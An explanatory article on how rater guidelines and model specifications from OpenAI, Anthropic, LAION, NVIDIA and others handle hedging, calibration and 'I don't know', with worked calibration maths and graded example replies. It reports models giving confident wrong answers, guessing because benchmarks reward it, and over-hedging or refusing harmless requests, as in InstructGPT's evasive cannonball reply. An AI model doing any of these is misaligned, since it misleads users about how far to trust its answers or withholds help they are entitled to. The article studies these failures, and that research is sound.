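# How Labeling Guidelines and Model Specifications Treat Hedging, Confidence and Admitting Ignorance

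## What hedging and calibration mean, and how written instructions reach a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. The doubt an answer expresses helps a reader decide whether to check it. Developers try to govern how models express doubt through written instructions. They give labeling guidelines to raters, the people they pay to compare, grade or write model answers. Some also publish a model specification, a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes that company's document as a "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both kinds of document can include rules on when a model should express doubt, when it should answer without qualification,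 and when it should admit that it does not know.

### Four replies to one question

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate the vocabulary with the capital of Mauritania, which is Nouakchott. With an abstention added to their three replies, the set looks like this:

| Reply | Kind |
|---|---|
| "It's Nouakchott." | Plain statement |
| "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | Answer with a strengthener |
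| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | Answer with a hedge |
| "I don't know." | Abstention |

A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim (Zhou and colleagues call it a weakener), and a strengthener is wording that raises it. A plain statement has neither. In an abstention, the model gives no answer and says so. A grader who checks only for the correct answer would give the plain, strengthened and hedged replies the same mark.

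Some phrases don't fit neatly into the table's categories. "Fairly sure", for example, falls between hedge and strengthener, and participants in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues varied widely in whether they relied on such wording. Hedges also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite when they have no doubt. A guideline that asks for "appropriate hedging" therefore leaves a good deal to each rater's judgment.

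### Calibration, and what it misses

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives 80% for each answer, and gets five right. Its confidence is 0.80, its accuracy 0.50, and the gap 0.30. Ten answers are thin evidence, since a model whose 80% was accurate would still get five or fewer right about one time in thirty. Researchers therefore use many more questions, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

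ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is the bin's average confidence. If the same model also gave 60% to ten other answers and got six right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. A perfect ECE is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, the result doesn't show whether the model was too confident or not confident enough. Ten answers given 50% confidence, of which eight are right, also produce a gap of 0.30, but there the model was not confident enough. The ECE alone therefore can't be used to decide whether a norm should require more hedging or less.

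ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Model B attaches 90% to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only Model B's confidence helps a reader choose which answers to check. Researchers call this ability to separate answers discrimination and often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A's AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance, and Model B's is about 0.81.

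The measure can favor the uninformative model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If a predictor always reports 0.5, its error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. But a predictor that reports every true probability exactly has an error of at least one third when each distinct value gets its own bin, because each report is then compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The paper also proves that, under earlier calibration measures, replacing all predictions with their average never raises the error. So a model could satisfy a norm that required only calibration by attaching the same mild doubt to every answer. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward discrimination as well as calibration.

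### Internal, stated and conveyed confidence

"Confidence" can mean three things. The first is internal confidence, the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the option letters. The second is the percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is, which is generated text like the rest of its answer. The third is the degree of certainty its wording conveys, whether or not anyone asked for it. A model asked for the capital of Mauritania might assign "Nouakchott" a probability of 0.55, reply "It's Nouakchott" without hedging, and write "90%" when asked how sure it is.

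Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared internal probabilities, stated percentages and wording in 23 open models across seven languages. To put numbers on wording, they asked crowdworkers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase suggested, and fitted a probability distribution to the replies. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by wording and then stated percentages. In a smaller test without answer options, wording was better calibrated than average token probability, which partly reflects fluency in free text, though both had large errors (ECE of 0.490 and 0.537 respectively).

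On individual questions, a model's stated confidence also agrees only weakly with its internal probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and compared the ratings with the models' internal probabilities. The correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

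These two studies disagree about instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues found that self-ratings were worse calibrated after it (an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191), while Terranova and colleagues found that it improved both stated percentages and wording. The models, tasks and prompts differ, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the measurement method can also change whether stated or token-based confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

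A model's internal, token-based probability and its stated confidence are probably both partial readouts of something richer inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) traces both measures in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to activity inside the network just before the answer. That activity predicted each measure beyond what the other could explain. But it separated right from wrong answers only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so a model that reported its internal state faithfully would still leave many errors unmarked.

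### From a guideline to a model's behavior

Of the ways written instructions reach a model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves the most steps. A developer starts with a model trained on a large body of text, usually fine-tunes it on example answers, and then collects comparisons between answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the developer and a data vendor agree on instructions for raters, often intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT are a well-known public example. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training commonly reduces these marks to a choice between A and B, and the collected choices make up the preference data.

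A reward model learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give two answers even odds of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the RLHF step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

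A guideline about hedging is hard to convey to a model through raters' comparisons. Suppose the guideline tells raters to prefer honest doubt to unsupported certainty, and a rater compares two answers to a question about the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The rater looks up the capital and reasonably picks the plain statement. The rater can't see whether the model had a 55% or a 99% chance of being right, so they judge the claim and can hardly judge whether the doubt was warranted. If the city were wrong, the same rater might prefer the hedge. But a reward model can reproduce that pattern only as far as it can tell right cities from wrong ones. Where it can't, it learns the average preference. If raters choose the plain version 60% of the time, the reward model scores the hedged version lower every time, and RLHF pushes the model away from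 hedging on all such questions.

Preference data also don't record why a rater chose one answer over another. The record is the same whether a rater rejects a hedge because it misstates the evidence or because it sounds weak. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. He adds that some biases, such as a liking for flattery, fall outside the criteria a developer would think to write down. Outsiders can seldom check how closely raters followed their instructions because, Lambert writes, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

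Models also learn habits of wording from other training material, and these can conflict with a developer's norm. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty in four public fine-tuning datasets and found more strengtheners than hedges in three of them, though ambiguous markers were the largest group in most of the four.

### Routes without a human rater

Some training replaces the human rater with an AI judge, a language model told to grade or compare answers. In an earlier account of its Constitutional AI method, Anthropic described training a model to critique and revise its own responses using written principles, then using AI feedback to evaluate outputs. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the company's new constitution to produce synthetic training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Developers can give the judge the written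 norm at every comparison, while a tired human rater may not consult it each time.

However, judges have their own biases. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of answers rated by an AI judge. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The share of responses containing a hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one benchmark, from 77% to 100% on another and from 11% to 55% on a third. These counts don't show how much of the added hedging was warranted, but when every response contains a hedge, readers can't use hedges to tell which responses are more likely to be wrong.

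A developer can also train a model on the specification itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) began as a draft meant to guide researchers and raters in RLHF, and the company was already working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment, for safety policies. A reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant policy text and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results. The developer then removes the policy text and fine-tunes a model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The same steps could teach a norm about hedging if the model writing the examples applies the norm well and the filter does not penalize doubt.

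### Two opposite failures

Over-hedging is expressing more doubt than the chance of error warrants, and overconfidence is expressing less. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied how often five open models hedged without being told to. They asked 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as the name of the chief in a question about a chief's tribe. The models left 75.3% of their wrong answers unhedged and hedged 11.1% of their right ones. The study did not count "likely" and "generally" as hedges, and counting them would somewhat lower the share of unhedged errors. A hedge on a right answer isn't always excessive either, since the answer may have been a lucky guess. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information, but the models hedged far too rarely for the number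 of errors they made.

Grading creates some of the pressure toward overconfidence. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about the benchmarks developers compete on.

Rewarding abstention reduces the incentive to guess, but it also leads a model to withhold some right answers. If Model B from the earlier example abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it avoids 35 wrong answers and withholds 15 right ones. An instruction to be more careful or more decisive moves this threshold. Only better discrimination reduces the number of right answers lost for each error avoided. Model A, which has no discrimination, can only answer everything or nothing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not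 To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in training, where the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewarding every expression of doubt to correct overconfidence can therefore cause over-hedging, and then penalizing hedges can bring the confident errors back.

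Developers acknowledge that their models do not always follow their written guidelines. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its own tests found 72% compliance with its Model Spec for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover the whole Spec, not only its passages on uncertainty, so these overall rates do not show where problems with hedging arise. A norm about uncertainty may be changed or lost at several points. The guideline may not address doubt, raters may interpret it in their own way, or a reward model may reduce a careful distinction to a general penalty for words like "maybe".

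## What instructions to human raters say about uncertainty

OpenAI published the best-known instructions to raters along with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt and graded the finished models. The contractors' priorities changed over the course of this work.

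### Truth first in the tests, helpfulness first in training

For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. On most tasks, raters were to place a more truthful or harmless output above a more helpful one. They could prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For example, if one reply to a cooking question gives a full recipe with a slightly wrong oven temperature and another gives two accurate but useless sentences, the rater should pick the recipe. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, the rater should pick the accurate reply.

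OpenAI's evaluation instructions address uncertainty in one example. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should refute the premise, because she never did, rather than say "It's not totally clear". That hedge is misleading because it implies that she went to jail. OpenAI published no example of a hedge that raters should reward, and no rule on where to rank "I don't know". The rating form had an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels, including one for hallucination (making up information), but none for over-hedging or overconfidence.

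Ouyang and colleagues report in an appendix that the raters who labeled the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learned from these raters' comparisons, so OpenAI put truth first when it graded InstructGPT but not when it trained the model. The researchers write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They did not put them first in training because doing so raised hard design questions, especially about when a model should refuse. A model that learned to refuse too broadly might turn down harmless requests.

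### The cannonball and the pumpkin

InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin, and several likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to "completely obliterating it". The researchers commented that the pumpkin would probably explode.

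"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" suggests that InstructGPT's over-hedging may have arisen partly because raters were told "to reward epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favored outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favor hedging too.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect this but did not test it. A test would require having two groups of raters label the same outputs, one with the humility instruction and one without, then training a model on each set of labels and comparing how much the two models hedge. The researchers write that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study. The evaluation instructions they print don't contain the phrase "epistemic humility", so a reader can't see how strongly the researchers stressed humility to raters or what examples they gave.

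Other causes could have produced the same answer. Raters might have mistaken a long list of possibilities for thoroughness, or the other answers might have been worse. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-3's answer to the same question was that the pumpkin is a strong magnet that would pull the cannonball in. A rater choosing between these two answers would rightly pick the hedged one, even though a plain "it would explode" would have been better than both.

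In another of the paper's examples, InstructGPT hedged in response to a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, set out several theories and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. Raters following the Clinton example should mark down this kind of answer, which they would have rewarded if told to reward all hedging. The researchers attribute the answer to a shortage of false-premise prompts in the training data, not to the humility instruction.

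### What "helpful" includes

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave its raters a much shorter text. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, asks raters to choose the more helpful of two replies on a scale from 1 to 8, and defines helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He warns against replies that break off, only promise to do the task, or run on into an invented conversation. He does not mention truth, doubt or ignorance, although he notes that he based the text partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT. Under his definition, raters can follow the instructions by choosing the more confident reply because they find it more useful, without checking it.

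Meta had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, each under its own guidelines. *Llama 2* (2023) defines helpfulness as how well a reply fulfills the user's request and provides the requested information, and gives detailed bomb-making instructions as an example of an unsafe reply. A false reply to a history question could do well on both counts if it looked complete, unless the rater checked the facts. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback for research, explicitly told its raters to consider whether a response was factual and warned them that responses often contain made-up information.

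Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, offers its clients a template called *Example RLHF guidelines*. It tells raters to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and to explain any trade-offs. Accuracy includes not misleading the user, but the template has no rule on hedging or admitting ignorance. It describes the goal as a model "calibrated to behave according to human expectations". Here "calibrated" means adjusted to what people want, which may conflict with calibration in the technical sense.

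*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, with guidelines that build on those of its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters rank replies first by helpfulness and then by correctness, but the helpfulness score is an overall judgment that already includes correctness and clarity. Raters also weigh the effect of errors rather than just counting them. In a worked example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a reply that names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong should beat one that gets both right but names England, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

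### From honesty to accuracy

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest definition of honesty in these texts. It proposed that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI adopted these terms for InstructGPT. An honest system, as the paper defines it, gives accurate information, is calibrated, expresses appropriate uncertainty without misleading people, and is honest about its own capabilities and knowledge. Imitating a humble and honest expert is not enough, because a model could learn where experts tend to write "I'm not certain" and copy the phrase regardless of its own chance of being wrong.

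A rater can't apply most of this to a single pair of replies, because judging calibration takes many answers. Askell and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to train some parts of honesty, including calibration on factual claims, without human input.

Developers who collected human judgments used a narrower test. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether a model's statements were true instead of whether the model was honest, because measuring honesty would mean comparing its output with its beliefs, which they could not infer. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues applied Anthropic's three criteria to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. Researchers have not settled on a definition since. *Prioritization First, Principles Second*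 (2025) separates epistemic honesty, which covers the limits of a model's knowledge and how it expresses uncertainty, from interactive honesty, which covers consistent and ethical behavior toward users.

Anthropic's basic instructions to raters left out most of the definition. *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*, posted by the GitHub user jareddk, is the text that Askell and colleagues link to as their contractor instructions. Raters were to choose the most helpful and honest response and to fact-check it if they could, because "lying isn't helpful". The text doesn't mention calibration, degrees of confidence or admitting ignorance.

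The same GitHub page contains a prompt for the model that covers uncertainty in much more detail. It describes an assistant that adds caveats when it isn't sure but doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. In one sample conversation, a user asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, and the assistant says its memory is hazy and suggests looking the election up. When the user says they have no internet access, it gives the winner and the number of seats as a recollection and asks the user to double-check. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if it had read this prompt, and that model wrote all the replies that raters compared at the start of the next project. The basic instructions gave raters no such examples of how to hedge.

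### Examples of good and bad doubt

Anthropic gave raters more detail in that next project, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Its expanded instructions include sample replies with comments. One set answers a user who wants to know the cost of flights from Dallas to Atlanta:

- A reply that quotes $317 for October 8 is "terrible", because the assistant can't know the price.
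- A reply that says only that it can't search the internet and so can't help is good, but less helpful than the best one.
- The best reply explains that it has no real-time information, recommends a search engine and estimates a few hundred dollars. The instructions call it "great" and "appropriately humble".

These comments give raters more guidance than a general request for humility would, because they rank a hedged estimate above a bare admission of ignorance, and both above an invented figure. But the praised reply also puts the trip at roughly 2,000 miles, when the two cities are only a little over 700 miles apart. The instructions still describe its advice as correct, so the person who wrote the example seems to have missed the error in a suitably modest answer.

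A second set of replies concerns introducing a new dog to a cat. The instructions criticize one reply for a made-up statistic and for being "quite overconfident", and say the assistant should be even more humble on important or sensitive questions. They also warn that humility shouldn't turn into irrelevant chatter. In a message to a smaller group of selected workers, Anthropic suggested asking nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, so that the model would learn to be humble but also to contradict the user. The message also suggested asking for vital information and treating either all inaccuracy or only confident inaccuracy as harmful. Under the second option, a wrong answer with a hedge is a smaller fault than the same answer without one. None of the other instructions described here draws that distinction so directly.

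### Where "I don't know" ranks

OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked replies to build an open dataset, has the clearest rule on abstention. The *Guidelines* from LAION, the nonprofit behind the project, tell contributors to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a factually correct one and above a factually incorrect one.

The rule ranks answers but does not specify how much better one is than another, which determines when a model should abstain. Suppose a reward model scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1. If "I don't know" scores 0, the model being trained does better on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If "I don't know" scores 0.5, the threshold is 75%, and if it scores −0.5, the threshold is 25%. All three sets of scores fit the rule. The rule also does not cover hedged answers, so contributors must decide for themselves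 whether "I think it's Nouakchott" should rank below "It's Nouakchott", and whether a wrong answer with a hedge is better or worse than no answer.

Other parts of LAION's guidelines call for more hedging. Contributors should penalize replies that lack adequate warnings or caveats, and writers should tell the user when information is unverified. On high-risk topics such as medicine and law, every reply must warn that language models can be wrong and advise the user to consult a professional before acting. This blanket warning doesn't distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones. LAION also tells writers not to dodge questions, which limits how often they can avoid mistakes by declining to answer.

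NVIDIA told its raters to generally prefer the reply that addresses the problem when a question rests on a false premise, is ambiguous or has no definite answer. Raters had a box to tick for an "unwarranted refusal", but they were not supposed to penalize a model for declining to name the Euro 2024 winner if it explained that its knowledge ended in May 2023. They were also told not to penalize a reply as out of date if it gave an older fact with its date, such as Spain's number of titles as of July 2021. Under these rules, a reply has to give a reason for its doubt, which a rater can check more easily than a general tone of caution.

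Under the same guidelines, raters skip many questions on which a model should express doubt, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, questions about events after July 2024, and tasks that need internet access or today's date. They would have skipped the Dallas flight question, for example. A reward model trained only on this dataset would therefore have few examples of good behavior in such cases to learn from.

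Instructions that favor admitting ignorance don't guarantee that a model trained on raters' choices will learn to do so. Anthropic's researchers wrote two test replies to a question about US presidential elections. In the better one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer, and the worse one is polished but contains errors. A reward model trained on the choices of Anthropic's raters scored the worse reply much higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* cautions that the human-written replies may have skewed the scores, because the model had been trained only on machine-written ones.

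Sparrow also became less likely to admit ignorance. Glaese and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes in which some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct reply is "I don't know". Before reinforcement learning, the model got 87% of those questions right after seeing a few worked examples. After reinforcement learning it got 65%, and the researchers say a major reason was that it answered "I don't know" much less often. The training combined several rewards, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the change.

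### Raters who can't judge the answer

All these rules depend on the rater being able to tell whether an answer is right. OpenAI generally told raters to skip an evaluation when they lacked the expertise. Lambert asks for light research and also lets raters skip. LAION asks contributors to research the facts and to leave a reply unrated if they are still unsure. Skipping prevents some bad labels, but the preference data may then include fewer of the difficult questions where a model most needs to learn when to hedge.

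Anthropic's expanded instructions told raters to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward false ones, but the paper says that the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking and largely left raters to their own intuitions. Raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which would have been among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

To make checking easier, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind broke their requirements into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and had raters judge one rule at a time. Because raters often lack the knowledge to judge a claim unaided, those comparing replies to factual questions saw a passage from a web search beside any reply that used one. They then judged whether that reply was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true, and whether the evidence convinced them that it was correct. They were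 not asked whether the reply's tone matched the strength of that evidence.

NVIDIA required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree, raters of code to have experience in software engineering, and raters of other languages to be fluent in them. They could search the web but not use AI tools. Mercor's template also assigns raters topics within their expertise.

Raters' own doubt mostly gets lost before training. Anthropic's raters could click a smaller button when they were unsure, but for its 2022 dataset the company threw out comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. AlpacaFarm counted "slightly better" choices, about 18% of the total, the same as clear preferences. DeepMind dropped "unsure" ratings when it calculated how often Sparrow broke its rules. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, is an exception because its raters scored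 their confidence in each judgment from 0 (very uncertain) to 3 (very certain). A developer could use such scores to give doubtful judgments less weight.

Tie-breaking rules can have side effects too. Wang and colleagues tell raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two replies they consider tied. Hedging usually adds words, so if two replies are identical except that one begins with "I'm not certain, but", and the rater can't tell whether the doubt is justified, this rule favors the reply without the hedge.

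Even with instructions, raters often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, and the raters for BeaverTails agreed on helpfulness about 62% of the time. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the instructions. For comparison, two raters choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time.

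### The texts side by side

The table covers the texts that give raters the most explicit directions.

| Text | Hedging | Admitting ignorance | Truth and helpfulness | Raters who lack expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Not in reply to a false premise | No rule printed | Truth first, with exceptions (helpfulness first in training) | Skip |
| jareddk, Anthropic's basic instructions | No rule | No rule | Choose the most helpful and honest | Fact-check if possible |
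| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, expanded instructions | Reward humility that comes with useful advice | Good, but below a hedged estimate | Never reward falsehoods | Fact-check specific claims |
| Glaese and colleagues, comparison task | No question about tone | No separate question | Rate plausibility and support, then choose the best | See web evidence where a reply uses it |
| Lambert, Hugging Face | No rule | No rule | Whatever the rater finds more useful | Light research, or skip |
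| LAION, OpenAssistant | Penalize missing caveats | Below correct, above incorrect | Both come first | Research, or skip |
| Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA | Prefer replies that address real uncertainty | No penalty if outdated knowledge is the stated reason | Overall helpfulness, then correctness | Web search, and specialists for some subjects |
| Mercor, template | No rule | No rule | Helpfulness, then accuracy | Work within own field |

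Little of the guidance that large developers now give their raters is public. The OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta texts described here date from 2021 to 2023 and were written for models the companies have long since replaced. Even then, the written instructions were only part of the guidance. OpenAI revised its text during the project and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its workers on Slack. Anthropic's basic instructions begin with a statement that the project is confidential.

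In 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, even though some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, had replaced human raters with GPT-4. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave, but it doesn't show when the company's raters skip a question or how they break a tie. Outsiders therefore can't check whether today's raters receive an instruction like the one that Ouyang and colleagues suspected of causing over-hedging.

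## What model specifications say about uncertainty

OpenAI wrote its first Model Spec, dated May 8, 2024, partly for raters. It based parts of the text on documentation it had already used for RLHF, but didn't say which. The Spec ranks "I don't know" among the possible answers, which the published InstructGPT instructions did not do.

### Five outcomes in order

In the first edition, the section called "Express uncertainty" is only a few lines long. When a question goes beyond the model's knowledge or reasoning abilities, the model should express uncertainty or hedge its final answer, after reasoning through alternatives where appropriate. OpenAI then ranks the outcomes from best to worst:

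1. Confident right answer
2. Hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. Hedged wrong answer
5. Confident wrong answer

LAION's guidelines for OpenAssistant use the same order but leave out hedged answers. OpenAI's ranking includes them, so hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one. Neither sets a threshold for how sure a model must be before it answers.

A rater who follows the ranking grades a hedged answer by whether it is correct, regardless of how unsure the model was. If a model is 55% sure that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott, "I think it's Nouakchott" is honest but ranks below "It's Nouakchott" because the answer is correct. Whether such judgments reward honest hedging overall depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one.

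OpenAI later added a caution directly below the ranking, explaining that the ranking doesn't mean the model should avoid expressing uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025, October 27 edition). The model should try to become more certain by reasoning further or using tools. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the model should search the web and give a dated estimate with its source. OpenAI treats presenting the 2022 census figure as the current population as a violation because the figure is probably out of date.

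The first edition also suggests wording for uncertain answers. A model with no leading guess can write "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "I was unable to solve". If it has a leading guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", it can write "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". OpenAI didn't quantify "decent likelihood", so a rater could reasonably take it to mean a 10% or a 40% chance of error. The list gives "I'm not sure" for cases without a guess, although people often say it before guessing.

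### What OpenAI had added by October 2025

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times, most recently on October 29, 2026. The February 2025 edition gives each section a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, and both still had those levels in October 2025. Context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A user who asks for the voice of a brash football pundit might override the guideline on hedging in the same way. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, and "Do not lie" also requires the model to be forthright about its confidence. A model speaking as the pundit can therefore drop a hedge only if doing so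 wouldn't mislead the user.

Under the October 2025 edition's rule of thumb, the model should communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", taking into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The words "or should" cover a user who would probably ignore the warning or doesn't see the danger. The first edition told the model only to "adjust" its confidence and hedging when stakes were high, without specifying whether to hedge more or less. The later edition calls for more caution and more explicit doubt when stakes are high. OpenAI also lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes such as incorrect medication dosages.

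This rule differs from a requirement to be calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the year a film came out and 90% sure that two medicines are safe to take together. A mistake about the film would do little harm, so the model may give the year without a hedge, but it should hedge on the medicines. This serves the user well, but a researcher measuring the calibration of the model's wording would count at least one of the answers as miscalibrated, because they express different levels of certainty when the model is equally confident in both.

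OpenAI also lists five causes of uncertainty:

- limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning
- outdated information
- an unclear request, or doubt about how the user will act on the answer
- questions that have no definitive answer, such as historical counterfactuals
- predictions about the future

New suggested phrases include the cause of the uncertainty where it may matter, such as "If my sources are correct" and "If my information is up to date". Unlike "I think", these phrases give the user something to check.

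The model should express uncertainty in conversational language and give a number, such as a percentage or a confidence interval, only if the user or developer asks. OpenAI doesn't explain this choice in the section. Ordinary words are vague, but Terranova and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions that percentages aren't necessarily more accurate.

A model that is unsure of a quantity should round it, use words such as "about", or give a range. For example, OpenAI accepts "over 100" or "100-150", introduced as estimates, when a user asks how many species of megafauna died out in the last ice age, but it grades a flat "127 species" as a violation. An exact figure can convey certainty without words such as "definitely", so a count of hedging words would miss it.

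### How the examples fix the meaning

OpenAI illustrates the section with sample replies, which it grades as compliant, as having minor issues or as violations. Two of the questions ask for an MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a fixed procedure computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text produces an entirely different string, so an almost correct answer is useless. A model may have memorized the hash of "hello" because it often appears in programming tutorials, but it is unlikely to have seen the hash of "gremlin". Another question comes from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students.

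| Question | Reply | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 hash of "hello" | Right hash, no hedge | Compliant |
| | Right hash, with a reason to trust it and a tool to compute it | Compliant |
| | Right hash after "If I remember correctly" | Minor issues |
| MD5 hash of "gremlin" | "I'm not sure", with a tool to compute it | Compliant |
| | Wrong hash after "I believe" | Violation |
| | Wrong hash, no hedge | Violation, and worse |
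| AIME problem | Correct solution | Compliant |
| | Failed attempts, then an admission and an offer to continue | Minor issues |
| | Wrong answer that names a doubtful assumption | Minor issues |
| | "This question is too hard for me" | Violation |
| | Wrong answer, no hedge | Violation |
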